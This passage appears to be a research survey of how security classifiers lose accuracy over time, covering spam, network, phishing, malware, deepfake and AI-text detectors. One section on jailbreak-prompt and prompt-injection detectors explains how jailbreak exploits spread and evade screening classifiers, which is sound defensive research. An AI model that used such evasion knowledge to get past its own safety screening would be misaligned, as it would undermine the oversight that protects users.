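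Calais Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers use a trick less once they notice that filters detect it. This is plausible, but some decline would occur anyway, because developers write rules for tricks that are currently common, and a trick at its peak is likely to become rarer. Spammers' use of HTML code to disguise words began to fall at the end of 2003, about half a year before the first SpamAssassin release with rules against it. Their use of illegal characters in subject lines increased after a 2003 release began to detect it, and fell only after 2008.

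The study also measures how many rules matched, not how much spam got past the filter. The old rules clearly became less useful, but a message that matches three rules instead of five may still score high enough for the filter to catch it.

### Ten years of network traffic

The largest decline in accuracy was on network traffic. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) used records collected from 348 honeypots at Kyoto University between November 2006 and December 2015. Honeypots are decoy computers set up to attract intruders, so about 90% of the connections in the data are attacks. Each record describes a connection by 14 features, including its duration, the service it used and the number of bytes sent.

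The paper tested eleven anomaly detectors, all trained without labels on traffic from 2006 to 2010. Each detector learns the usual pattern of the data and scores each new connection by how unusual it looks. The table gives the ROC-AUC of five of the detectors.

| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
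| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| COPOD | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |

By 2014 and 2015, none of the eleven detectors did better than chance, and most did far worse. They usually scored attacks as less unusual than harmless connections, so reversing their verdicts would have been more accurate.

The ranking reversed because both kinds of traffic had changed. Harmless connections no longer resembled the harmless traffic of the training years, but the newer attacks did. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that one likely cause is that the share of DNS traffic (requests to look up domain names) jumped from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. When they tested BERT month by month, its performance on harmless traffic declined slowly for years and then dropped suddenly just before 2014.

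The researchers describe the drift as natural and list causes such as users joining or leaving the network and software updates, although they also mention new weaknesses that intruders can exploit. Their experiment did not include a retrained detector for comparison. They did test ways of updating a detector year by year, but only with data up to 2010, and the best one improved ROC-AUC by about 3 points on average. These results don't show whether a detector retrained on traffic from 2013 would have worked well on traffic from 2014.

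Honeypots attract an unusual mix of traffic, so the accuracy of an ordinary company's detector might change differently over time. But Zhang also found drift in records from a working security operations centre, so the problem is not limited to honeypots.

### A phishing detector that declined despite daily retraining

*BadDomains* (Seweryn, Białczak and Chytry-Trzeciak, 2026) describes a detector that tries to identify phishing domains shortly after they are registered under Poland's .pl ending. Its F1 was 0.79 for September 2023 to March 2024, but fell to 0.17 for the 132 days from 29 November 2024, when the detector went into use. Because the team retrained the model every day, this drop does not measure the decline of a fixed classifier.

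Phishing had meanwhile fallen from 0.85% of new .pl domains to 0.15%. If precision and recall had both been 0.79 at first, this decline alone would have reduced F1 to about 0.53. The rest of the drop in F1 must have another cause.

The detector's earlier F1 of 0.79 required a recall of at least 65%, but between April and July 2025 it caught only 12% of phishing domains with its original threshold. Seweryn and colleagues then began adjusting the threshold every day based on the recent share of phishing, which doubled recall to 24% and raised F1 from 0.19 to 0.30. The original threshold had therefore become too strict, perhaps because daily retraining on data with so little phishing had lowered the model's scores, but the detector still missed three quarters of phishing domains after the adjustment.

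Poland's national warning list gained 6% more domains per day in the second period than in the first, but the share ending in .pl fell from 14.4% to 3.2%. Phishers who still used .pl also put their fake pages on subdomains more often, and subdomains do not appear in the registry's data. Seweryn and colleagues suggest that the warning list and close cooperation between the registry and the national security team may have made .pl more expensive to use than other endings. If so, the defences drove many phishers away from .pl, and those who remained were harder to detect from registration data.

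The labels are somewhat uncertain. The adjusted detector flagged 94 domains that were not on the warning list, and 16 of them showed signs of phishing. Counting those 16 as correct would raise F1 from 0.30 to about 0.36, still less than half its original value.

### Why the speed of decline differs

Few of these results allow a direct comparison of how quickly classifiers lose accuracy. The web-address test lasted 100 days and its results are mainly overall errors, the spam experiment covers less than a year, and the honeypot results are averages over several years. The results for generated domain names and Android apps are the most comparable, because both include false negative rates measured several years after training. On generated domain names, MIT's false negative rate rose from 7% in the first year after its training data ended to about 11% in the sixth. On the LAMDA Android apps,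 LightGBM's rose from about 20% after two years to an average of 64% from the fourth year on.

The way DGArchive works probably explains part of this difference. Its researchers calculate all the names that a known formula produces, so an old family can supply many familiar names every year. An Android archive contains only apps that someone submitted for scanning, so an old family disappears from it when people stop submitting its apps.

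The difficulty of changing an attack may also matter. The operators of a botnet must rewrite the malware to change their formula, then install the new version on machines they have already infected, whereas a phisher only has to buy another domain. *INFERMAL* (2025) cites anecdotal evidence that low registration prices attract criminals. But classifiers don't always lose accuracy quickly when attacks are easy to change. The web-address classifier still made few errors despite a constant supply of new names, probably because a scammer who buys a new domain often keeps the same hosting company and similar wording.

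Attackers can also adapt faster if they find out quickly what gets blocked. Anyone can install SpamAssassin and test a message against it in seconds. Phishers usually have to wait longer. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports that half of the domains that criminals registered for phishing went undetected for more than 16 days, and half of the hijacked domains for more than 86 days, after registration. But the honeypot detectors had by far the largest decline, even though Dragoi and colleagues ran them only on stored records and no attacker ever received a verdict from them. This suggests that fast feedback is not the main cause of decline, because spam filters would then be expected to age faster than the honeypot detectors.

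Whether a detector learns from labelled examples seems to explain that case better. A classifier trained on labelled examples can ignore changes in harmless data that have nothing to do with attacks. An anomaly detector has no labels to show which changes matter, so it may start flagging normal traffic as suspicious when that traffic changes.

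## Archives of jailbreak prompts and synthetic media

Companies that run chatbots use classifiers to screen prompts, and journals and social media users rely on other classifiers to recognise AI-generated text, images and video. The dated archives for testing these classifiers mostly cover shorter periods than the Android ones, but they contain a kind of change that malware archives rarely isolate. A detector of AI-generated images faces new inputs whenever a new image generator is released, even if nobody is trying to evade the detector.

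### Ten months of jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak prompt is an input meant to make a language model ignore its safety training. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks this fixed detector missed (its false negative rate) rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

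They compared it with two detectors that they retrained every week. One learned from correct labels for all the prompts so far, and the other from its own predictions, so the second needed no human labels after the first month. The table gives averages over the whole test period.

| Detector | FNR at an FPR of 1% | FNR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
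| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

In the last month, the fixed detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 2.5% at a rate of 1%.

The evidence for a decline is also stronger at an FPR of 0.1% than at 1%. Piet and colleagues repeated the main experiment ten times with different random seeds, and the uncertainty in the fixed detector's average FNR was 2 percentage points in either direction. At an FPR of 1%, that average could therefore have been as low as the retrained detectors' average, but at 0.1% the gap is too large for random variation to explain. However, an FPR of 0.1% means fewer than 20 false alarms in the whole collection, so a few unusual harmless prompts can determine the threshold.

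### How votes shaped the data

Each jailbreak prompt in the collection combines a reusable text, called an exploit, with a harmful request. About 3,000 of the 3,900 prompts use 76 exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the exploits that worked. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 snapshots of the site from the Internet Archive and used the votes to simulate which exploits people would have chosen each day.

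The researchers drew ten prompts a day. Each was equally likely to come from a simulated novice, who picks exploits in proportion to the exploits' total net votes, or from a simulated experienced user, who picks them in proportion to how fast their votes are growing. An exploit entered the simulation on the day it gained the most votes, and every prompt got a different harmful request. The other 900 or so jailbreaks came from sites such as Reddit and Discord and were checked by hand. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

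The dates of the harmless prompts are therefore real, but the mix of jailbreaks on a given day is mostly an estimate. The simulation may make drift look slower than it was, because a popular exploit can keep its votes after a chatbot's developers have blocked it. It may also make new exploits seem to emerge more suddenly than they did, because it leaves out the days before their peak.

The final figure is also fragile because the number of exploits is small. An average month has about 390 jailbreak prompts, so an FNR of 5.5% means about 21 missed prompts. One moderately popular exploit that the detector did not recognise could account for all of them.

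Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector or do not try to evade it. The votes rewarded exploits that worked against the chatbot, whose developers kept training it to resist known exploits. The drift is therefore adversarial in the broad sense that people were trying to defeat a defence, but the replay does not include attempts to defeat this detector.

### When a detector can teach itself

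Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the exploits changed slowly. Each week's detector still labeled almost all of the next week's prompts correctly, so the next detector could be trained on those labels.

Retraining a detector on its own labels was less reliable when it started with less data. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the fixed detector missed 2.0% of jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%. A detector retrained weekly on its own labels missed 2.5%, and one retrained every two months missed 3.7%. At an FPR of 0.3%, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels lowered the FNR from 4.5% to 2.7%, but retraining every two months did not lower it. Weekly retraining on correct labels lowered the FNR to 0.2% at both FPRs. The detectors that used their own labels probably did worse because they were trained on their early errors.

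Sudden changes in jailbreaks are a bigger problem than gradual ones. Piet and colleagues also tested their self-taught detector on prompts from two automated jailbreak methods that don't appear in the archive. It caught only 9% of the prompts from one method and 12% from the other. The slow decline in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work when a very different kind of jailbreak becomes common.

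### Prompt classifiers since 2023

More recent work provides little evidence of how fast prompt classifiers lose accuracy. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), which proposes an alarm for new kinds of jailbreak, cites Piet and colleagues as its evidence that detectors get worse over time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests similar alarms on streams of prompts with an artificial change at a known point. These tests measure how quickly an alarm detects such a change, but not how often changes occur in practice or how much they reduce accuracy.

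Some evidence comes from a prompt classifier that the company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Sangfor monitored the traffic behind it from April to June. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six kinds of threat that got through, three of them new forms of jailbreak and three harmful topics that the company had not previously addressed. The researchers selected these threats because the classifier struggled with them, so they cannot be used to estimate its overall FNR or determine whether that rate was rising. The classifier may have been weak on the three neglected topics since it was deployed.

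A classifier can also do badly on new prompts for reasons other than the passage of time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares results on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks with those on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored only 6.5 points lower on the new ones. One possible reason is that some classifiers' training data included the public prompts or very similar ones. In that case, the 91.0% was inflated from the start, and a researcher who used it as a baseline would greatly overestimate the effect of time.

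A better archive now exists for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page to redirect an AI agent that reads it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 32,187 examples from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026, and recorded the date of each. Researchers could train a detector on the early examples and test it month by month on the later ones. This test would probably underestimate the detector's false negative rate, because most of the candidate pages came from either an existing classifier's alarms or a search for 25 text patterns, and the archive probably lacks many injections that neither method recognised.

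### Two versions of a deepfake collection

Deepfakes are videos in which AI changes what a real person appears to say or do. In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, Richings, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) trained one detector on each of two versions of DeepSpeak, a collection of real and fake webcam videos, and tested both detectors on both versions. They estimate that the second version represents about six months of progress in deepfake technology. The two versions show different people, and their fakes were made with different software.

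| Trained on | Tested on | ROC-AUC | Fakes missed | Real videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Older version | 0.997 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| Older version | Newer version | 0.902 | 35.8% | 4.2% |
| Newer version | Newer version | 0.998 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Newer version | Older version | 0.945 | 2.2% | 24.2% |

The older detector missed more than a third of the newer fakes. A detector of the same design that had trained on similar fakes missed fewer than 1%, so the newer fakes were not inherently hard to detect.

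But the newer detector also did worse on the older videos, where it flagged almost a quarter of the real ones as fake. Progress in deepfake technology can't explain that loss, so the two versions must differ in other ways that affect a detector. Some of those differences may also have contributed to the older detector's errors. Richings and colleagues think the newer detector did better overall because its training videos were more varied and the older fakes were easier to spot.

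The types of fake also changed. Slightly more than half of the fakes in the newer test set are avatars, in which software animates a single still picture, while the older version has none. If the older detector still caught 98.7% of the other types, as it did on its own test set, it would have produced the same overall result by missing about two thirds of the avatars. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of gradual improvement in existing methods from the effect of a new one.

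Continuing to train the old detector worked better than starting from a general image-recognition model when the training data included videos of only a few dozen people from the newer version, but worse when it included about 100 people or more. After training on half of the new data, the detector that started from the general model had an F1 of 81% for avatars, compared with 62% for the one that started from the old detector. The old detector's training on earlier fakes apparently made it harder to adapt to the new type.

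### Testing on generators that did not exist yet

In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025) ordered six collections of fake images and videos by release date, from 2018 to 2024. They simulated those years month by month, updating small detectors with eight methods in a total of 618 configurations. At each stage, they also tested the current detector on the collections that had not yet come out. Average ROC-AUC on these future collections was mostly between 0.47 and 0.57, where 0.5 is random guessing.

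To describe how quickly the remaining skill disappears, they define a transfer decay factor. It is the average, over configurations and stages, of this ratio:

(ROC-AUC two collections ahead − 0.5) / (ROC-AUC one collection ahead − 0.5)

A factor of 1 would mean that a detector did as well two collections ahead as one ahead. They obtained 0.54, so a detector loses about half of its advantage over guessing with each further collection. The best result on the next collection was 0.594, which is 0.094 better than guessing. Three collections after that, the result would be 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54³, or about 0.515.

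Fontana and colleagues conclude that even the best detector falls to random guessing within three steps. But the 0.515 comes from this formula rather than from a test, and that detector was already close to guessing at the first step. The factor is also unreliable when a detector is barely better than chance. For example, if ROC-AUC is 0.51 one collection ahead and 0.52 two ahead, the ratio is 2.

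The six collections also differ greatly in content, as well as age. The first contains 620 small videos with swapped faces, and the last two contain images generated entirely by Stable Diffusion. Such images may have none of the signs that a face-swap detector detects, even if they were made in the same month as the detector.

Detectors do far better on new generators when the task stays the same. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) used AI-GenBench, a collection of images from 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024. They sorted the generators by release date and split them into groups of four, each covering a little under a year on average. They then trained a detector on all the groups up to a certain point and tested it on the next group. With standard training, the average ROC-AUC on the next group ranged from 0.85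 to 0.95 across four types of detector.

The weakest detector's ROC-AUC rose from 0.85 to 0.93 when the researchers used milder image alterations in training but compressed each image up to three times, as happens when people repeatedly share a picture online. Part of a large loss on new generators may therefore come from training on images that were too clean or too similar.

These figures measure performance only one group ahead, and each is an average over all the stages, so a sharp drop at one stage might not show. Pellegrini and colleagues cite earlier work that found such drops when the underlying method of generating images changed.

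### Images posted on X

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used images that people had posted on X, whereas the DeepSpeak and AI-GenBench tests don't show what people actually post. Users had written Community Notes, which are public corrections to misleading posts, on these images. The study selected 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and the same number of real photographs that had appeared with false descriptions. It tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models that can interpret images, without retraining any of them. The table covers four of the six and gives the share of AI-generated images each one caught.

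| Detector | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialised) | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| BFree (specialised) | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 (general) | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (general) | 61.1% | 45.7% |

These figures are recall, so RINE's FNR rose from about 25% to 61%. Its accuracy over real and fake images together fell from 74% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Chrysidis and colleagues describe the FPRs as relatively stable. If half of the images in each period were real, RINE's accuracy and recall imply that its FPR rose from about 26% to 31%, a small change compared with the loss of recall. But an FPR that high would make the detector unsuitable for automatic blocking in any of these years.

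The test shows that later images were harder for these detectors, but it is not a strict replay because RINE (published in 2024) and BFree (2025) are newer than the earliest test images. The general models may have seen some of the older images in training, which would inflate their results on those images. The test also had no retrained control, so the figures do not show how many of the newer images an up-to-date detector would have caught.

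The labels may account for part of the decline. An image entered the collection only if an X user had questioned it. In 2023, users may have noticed mainly the images with obvious flaws. Later they could ask AI tools for help, which the notes often cite, so they may have correctly labeled more of the convincing fakes. The detectors would then have faced harder images even if the generators had not improved. In a manual check, 91% of the labels for AI-generated images were correct. Errors at that rate would lower measured recall somewhat, but they could explain a steep decline only if they had become much more common over time.

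### AI-written text

The clearest comparison between fixed and retrained detectors comes from a study of text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed. The abstracts were rewritten by 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. Every detector had to distinguish the rewrites from the originals at a false positive rate of 1%.

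Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company caught between 85% and almost 100% of rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions tested. But detectors trained on earlier OpenAI models caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5, and those trained on earlier Meta models caught only 4% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer.

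The fixed detectors varied just as much, so no single annual rate of decline would describe them all. A detector trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI model from GPT-5 on, but one trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8.

Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each pair of model versions used each word. The more the word frequencies differed, the fewer rewrites a detector trained on one version caught from the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). This held after they adjusted for the time between releases, so how much a new model changes its wording seems to matter more than how many months have passed.

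Detectors trained on three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. If newer text were harder to detect only because it is closer to human writing, these detectors should have caught the older text easily. The newer models' writing differs from human writing in its own way, and a detector that learns only those differences does not recognise text from older models.

Regular retraining helped but did not solve the problem. A single detector trained on all 23 versions still missed 34% of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Using 23 separate detectors together caught almost everything but wrongly flagged 12% of the human abstracts. The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites. All the human abstracts came from 2009 to 2018, so the study can't show whether false alarms would also increase as people's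 writing changes.

Less controlled comparisons give conflicting results on whether newer models are harder to detect. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) tested detectors on human text that AI had lightly polished. The detectors flagged 45% of the texts with minimal changes by Llama 2, but only 25% to 32% for several newer models. In *LLMTrace* (2025), one detector's F1 was about 0.11 higher for each year later that a generator was released. The researchers warn against attributing this to the generators' newness, because the detector's training data contained few texts from small older models and many from models like the recent ones.

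Detectors may lose little accuracy over time if no new generator appears. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as detectors on 200 stories published or generated after their training data ended. They identified the authors about as well as they did for older fiction. However, the same two models had written the AI stories, so the test did not include an unfamiliar AI writer.

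### Realism, evasion and selection

None of these archives contains adversarial drift in the narrow sense of changes made in response to the detector under test. Companies that make generators usually want realistic pictures or useful text, and a side effect may be that a detector loses the clues it relied on. Nakajima and Mizuno produced all the rewrites in their experiment themselves, using the same instructions for every model and without trying to avoid detection, so the collapse in detection at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer is natural drift. The DeepSpeak result is similar, since its makers chose new software to keep the collection up to date. In both cases, natural drift alone was enough to make a fixed detector miss many more fakes.

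Someone who wants to pass off a fake photograph as real can generate many versions, run them through a public detector and post one that it does not flag. If the detector catches 90% of a generator's images and its mistakes are independent of one another, there is an 88% chance that it will miss at least one of 20 images. If more people selected images this way, the detector's measured false negative rate would rise, even though neither the detector nor the generator had changed.

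People could also select images without considering detectors. They probably prefer to post the most convincing of several images, and these may contain fewer of the flaws that detectors rely on. The images in the study of X had gone through some such selection, but Chrysidis and colleagues could not observe the discarded versions. Better generators and more careful selection would both lower recall without changing the results for real photographs, so the stable false positive rates do not show which was responsible. Comparing the posted images with unselected ones from the same generators and months could help separate the two effects.

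## Observations of deployed detectors

Once a detector is on sale, a malware author can buy it, scan a new program with it, and keep changing the program until the detector no longer flags it. Unlike most replays, records from deployed detectors can therefore include adversarial drift in the narrow sense.

Records from deployed detectors are also harder to interpret. Operators keep updating their detectors. Daily retraining of the Polish phishing detector, for example, hid how much accuracy a fixed model would have lost. Several defences usually work at once, so a mail filter may seem to get worse only because a blocklist has started to remove the easiest spam before it reaches the filter. Companies decide which results to publish. The detector also influences its own labels, because analysts look mainly at what it flags.

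A common compromise is to freeze a copy of a product in a laboratory while customers keep using the updated version. The people who wrote the malware used in such a test could try it on the updated version, which they were working to evade, but they had no reason to evade the frozen copy.

### Spam filters in live use

*"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) is an early account of what changes when a filter goes into use. Fawcett objected that data miners treated spam as a fixed text-classification task, whereas a real filter serves one person's mailbox over time and faces people who want to defeat it.

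The paper traces how spammers responded to each kind of filter. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", which mail programs began to discard. When filters began scanning message text for words like "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put invisible HTML comments in the middle of words. Some filters then stripped out the stray punctuation and counted it as a sign of spam. Spammers responded to filters that weigh every word by padding their messages with ordinary English words that the reader would barely see.

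These disguises are unusually good evidence of adversarial drift, since nobody has an ordinary reason to hide a comment inside the word "click". They don't show which filter the spammers were trying to evade, or how much spam got through because of them. Fawcett gives examples but does not measure any filter's accuracy over time.

Much of the change in spam was unrelated to filters. Fawcett ran a statistical test on an archive from 2002 and found words that surged for a week or two and then faded, such as "nigeria" and "beneficiary" during a wave of bank-transfer scams. In April 2003, spammers sent out large numbers of advertisements for playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, but the campaign soon died down. A filter trained that month would have learned words that were of little use by the summer.

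The daily share of spam in one person's mail also ranged from 32% to 90% within a single month, which is enough to change a filter's precision noticeably even if its error rates stay the same.

Fawcett noted that data miners were not used to an environment that reacts to their work, and suggested that they might hide how a filter works, build deception into it, or release new versions faster.

### Measuring malware with ageing models

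The security company Sophos tried to measure how fast malware was changing in response to such pressure. In *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, Harang and Ducau (2018) used 16 monthly sets of 3 million Windows programs each, from January 2017 to April 2018. Each set contained programs first seen that month by a service that gathers files from many sources, and about 30% were malicious. They trained one neural network per month and ran it, unchanged, on all the later months. This was a replay, since none of the 16 models protected anyone, but malware authors could react to the commercial products in use throughout the period.

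They recorded each model's confidence rather than its error rate, using a network designed to detect unfamiliar files. An ordinary network can assign high confidence to a file unlike anything in its training data. In this design, each class has many output units instead of one, and training pushes the units of the correct class towards equal values. Their values are similar for files near the training data and diverge elsewhere. The network multiplies these values, so differences between them lower the result. With two units, for example, values of 0.5 and 0.5 multiply to 0.25, which rescales to 1, while 0.9 and 0.1 multiply to 0.09, which rescales to 0.36. Confidence is the sum of these results over both classes. It is low for files unlike the training data and for files on the border between malicious and harmless.

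On average, the share of files with a confidence of 0.1 or less rose by about 1 percentage point per quarter, and the share with 0.9 or more fell by about 4 points. Harang and Ducau attribute the rise to new malware arriving and the fall to old malware going out of use. They conclude that most drift comes from the loss of familiar samples and that innovation is slow.

The figures don't fully support that reading. The three confidence groups add up to 100%, so if the top group loses 4 points and the bottom group gains 1, the middle group gains 3. Most of what replaced the familiar files was therefore moderately unfamiliar, and could include old malware that its developers had partly rewritten. The monthly sets were also about 70% harmless, so ordinary software may have produced much of the change. In their talk slides, Harang and Ducau warn of large error bars and say that the rates will vary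 with the model and the data.

The effect can vary widely between malware families. The January training data contained neither WannaCry, which spread around the world in May 2017, nor HWorld. The January model was still highly confident about 56% of the WannaCry samples and detected more than 99.9% of those, probably because WannaCry resembled earlier ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment). It was highly confident about only 2.75% of the HWorld samples and detected 94.3% of those. The paper does not give detection rates for the other samples, which include nearly all of HWorld.

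New training data closed the gap quickly. A model whose training month included 1,365 WannaCry samples and 12,583 HWorld samples was highly confident about 97.65% of WannaCry and 99.96% of HWorld. In an illustration in the slides, after six weeks a model makes many errors in some clusters of similar files but is still mostly right in others.

As a second measure, Harang and Ducau took nine common families that appeared in every month and calculated the straight-line distance from each new sample to the nearest member of its family from January 2017. Each file was represented by 1,024 numbers, so these are distances between points in a 1,024-dimensional space. If a family kept changing, its distances would keep growing. Only one family, the Ramnit-A worm, showed a possible trend. In most of the others, even the most unusual 1% of samples moved away slightly around July 2017 and were back to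 normal a month later.

In the abstract of their talk, Harang and Ducau promise "some surprising findings" but don't list them. They also mention Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its parameters, but their paper and slides report only confidence and distance. The most surprising published result is probably the stability of the families. Harang and Ducau take it, together with the low rate of innovation, as a sign that few malware authors were using techniques to evade machine learning.

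Three things weaken that conclusion. The family names came from Sophos's antivirus product, so a variant that had changed enough to lose its name would have dropped out of the family and could not increase the distances. Choosing families that were present in all 16 months also favours stable ones. Finally, a malware author may need only a small change to get past a detector, if it affects features the detector relies on.

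### Antivirus products cut off from updates

Testing laboratories have stopped updating antivirus products and then tested them on malware that appeared later. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test May 2010* (2010) covers 20 products last updated on 10 February 2010. The products scanned 27,271 malicious files that appeared between 11 and 18 February, without running them. They detected 43% of the files on average, ranging from 11% for Kingsoft to 63% for TrustPort and Panda.

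How readily a product raised alarms does not explain the differences in detection. Microsoft's product detected 59% of the malware with 3 false alarms, while K7's detected 50% with 193. The choice of files also mattered, because the "new" malware was not equally new to every product. Industry records showed that some vendors had seen certain files months or even years before others.

Vendors could also opt out of a published report. According to AV-Comparatives' *Proactive/retrospective test* (2010), AVG, Kingsoft, McAfee, Norman and Trend Micro, all in the lower half of the February ranking, chose not to appear in the report on the following round. Removing them from the February results would have raised the average from 43% to 49% without any product improving.

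AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016) reported much higher block rates than the 2010 test, but the tests differed too much to establish whether frozen products had become effective for longer. In the later test, 12 products blocked between 47% and 99% of 1,463 files, and Bitdefender's result rose from 50% in 2010 to 99%. The later test also ran every file that the scan had missed, which gave the products a second chance to block it based on its behaviour. The laboratory had also picked mainly widespread malware, and taking part was still optional.

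Neither test measured the same products on older malware, so they give a detection level but no rate of decline. Virus Bulletin, another testing organisation, designed its test to make that comparison. Hawes (2009), in *VB RAP testing*, describes the original version, which used malware from each of the three weeks before the freeze and the week after it. Hawes expected detection to fall slightly over the first three weeks, because vendors had less time to respond to newer malware, and more sharply after the freeze. The trial averages roughly followed this pattern, but many products did worse on malware from the oldest week than on malware from the last week before the freeze. Over such short periods, differences between batches of malware can outweigh the effect of age.

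By 2017 the test used five-day periods. The table gives averages of the results in *VB100 Comparative Review* (Grooten, 2017) for 30 products on Windows 7.

| When the malware appeared | Product | Average detection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 days before the test | Updated, online | 88% |
| 1 to 5 days before the test | Updated, online | 86% |
| 1 to 5 days after the freeze | Frozen, offline | 65% |
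| 6 to 10 days after the freeze | Frozen, offline | 48% |

The products lost their internet connection as well as their updates, and the test can't show how much each loss contributed to the fall from 86% to 65%. Many products look up suspicious files on the vendor's servers, so a disconnected one would do worse even on the day of the freeze.

The fall from 65% to 48% is easier to interpret, since the same frozen, offline products scanned both sets. It is very steep for five days, whereas Drebin held steady for nine months in the Android replay. The products varied widely. K7's detection rate halved from 60% to 30%, MSecure's fell only from 62% to 55%, and AVG's rose slightly. The 30 products were also not fully independent. Nine of them scored between 51.4% and 51.9% on the last set, probably because several vendors license the same scanning engine. If that engine missed one large campaign,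 the average would drop a lot.

The comparison with Drebin is also unfair because antivirus products combine general rules with signatures, which are patterns that analysts write to match particular malware. A small change to a file can stop a signature from matching, but a classifier that weighs thousands of features may still detect the file. Grooten notes that, to avoid signatures, attackers constantly change the small programs that download malware, but they change the malware itself much less often.

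Malware authors' access to the products may also have lowered detection rates. Authors can scan a new program with the leading products before release and release only versions that the products miss. If they did, malware that appeared the day after a freeze would already have evaded nearly the same product, and detection would drop at once rather than gradually. This would fit the low detection rates in the first week, but neither laboratory could observe what malware authors did before release.

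### The Cylance test

SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018) reports a very different result. The British testing company took a version of CylancePROTECT, a machine-learning antivirus product, with a model from May 2015. It disconnected the product from the internet and exposed it to 45 malicious programs that first appeared between 11 and 33 months after the model. The product stopped 43 of them. On average, they were 25 months newer than the model.

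Cylance sponsored the test, chose the product and models, and supplied the models. But it had no chance to tune them to the malware, because SE Labs collected the files itself and showed them to Cylance only after verification and testing. SE Labs also states that it left out no results.

The choice of malware limits the result more. The 45 programs were five variants each of nine well-publicised families, including WannaCry, Petya and Locky. Even if they had been a random sample of later malware, missing 2 of 45 would be consistent with a true false negative rate from about 0.5% to 15%. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample was not random and a detector tends to catch or miss variants of one family together. Most of the families were ransomware, which has to encrypt a victim's files to work and may therefore be easy to recognise. The Sophos model from January 2017, before the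 WannaCry outbreak, also recognised much of that family.

SE Labs checked for false alarms with 50 popular applications and 50 websites. The product quarantined one spreadsheet viewer, which SE Labs did not count as an error because the viewer came with potentially unwanted code. Even with no false alarms among 50 applications, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%, which is far too high for most companies. A model that flags files this readily could keep catching new malware for years.

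SE Labs also ran the same attacks against Cylance models from October 2015, June 2016 and April 2017, which is close to a retrained control, and got similar results. This suggests that newer training data made little difference for these 45 programs, but the oldest model had missed only two, so there was little room for improvement. SE Labs didn't report how the May 2015 model performed on malware from 2015, so the test can't show how much that model's detection declined.

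The test supports only the claim that an old classifier can still stop many famous attacks two years later. It doesn't contradict the Virus Bulletin results, which cover a much broader range of malware and mostly a different kind of detector.

### A deepfake detector under constant attack

The closest thing to a record of attackers working against a known group of detectors comes from an open online competition. Miyachi and Uys (2026) describe it in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, a paper about a product of their own company, BitMind. Some participants submit fake images and videos and earn more when these fool the current detectors. Others submit detectors, and the best one wins the whole reward for its round. BitMind develops the winning designs further and releases them as dated snapshots that then stay fixed.

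Miyachi and Uys tested three image-detector snapshots on the same 25,099 images and three video-detector snapshots on one set of videos. The fakes came from recent generators whose output was not in the oldest snapshots' training data.

| Snapshot | ROC-AUC, images | ROC-AUC, videos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

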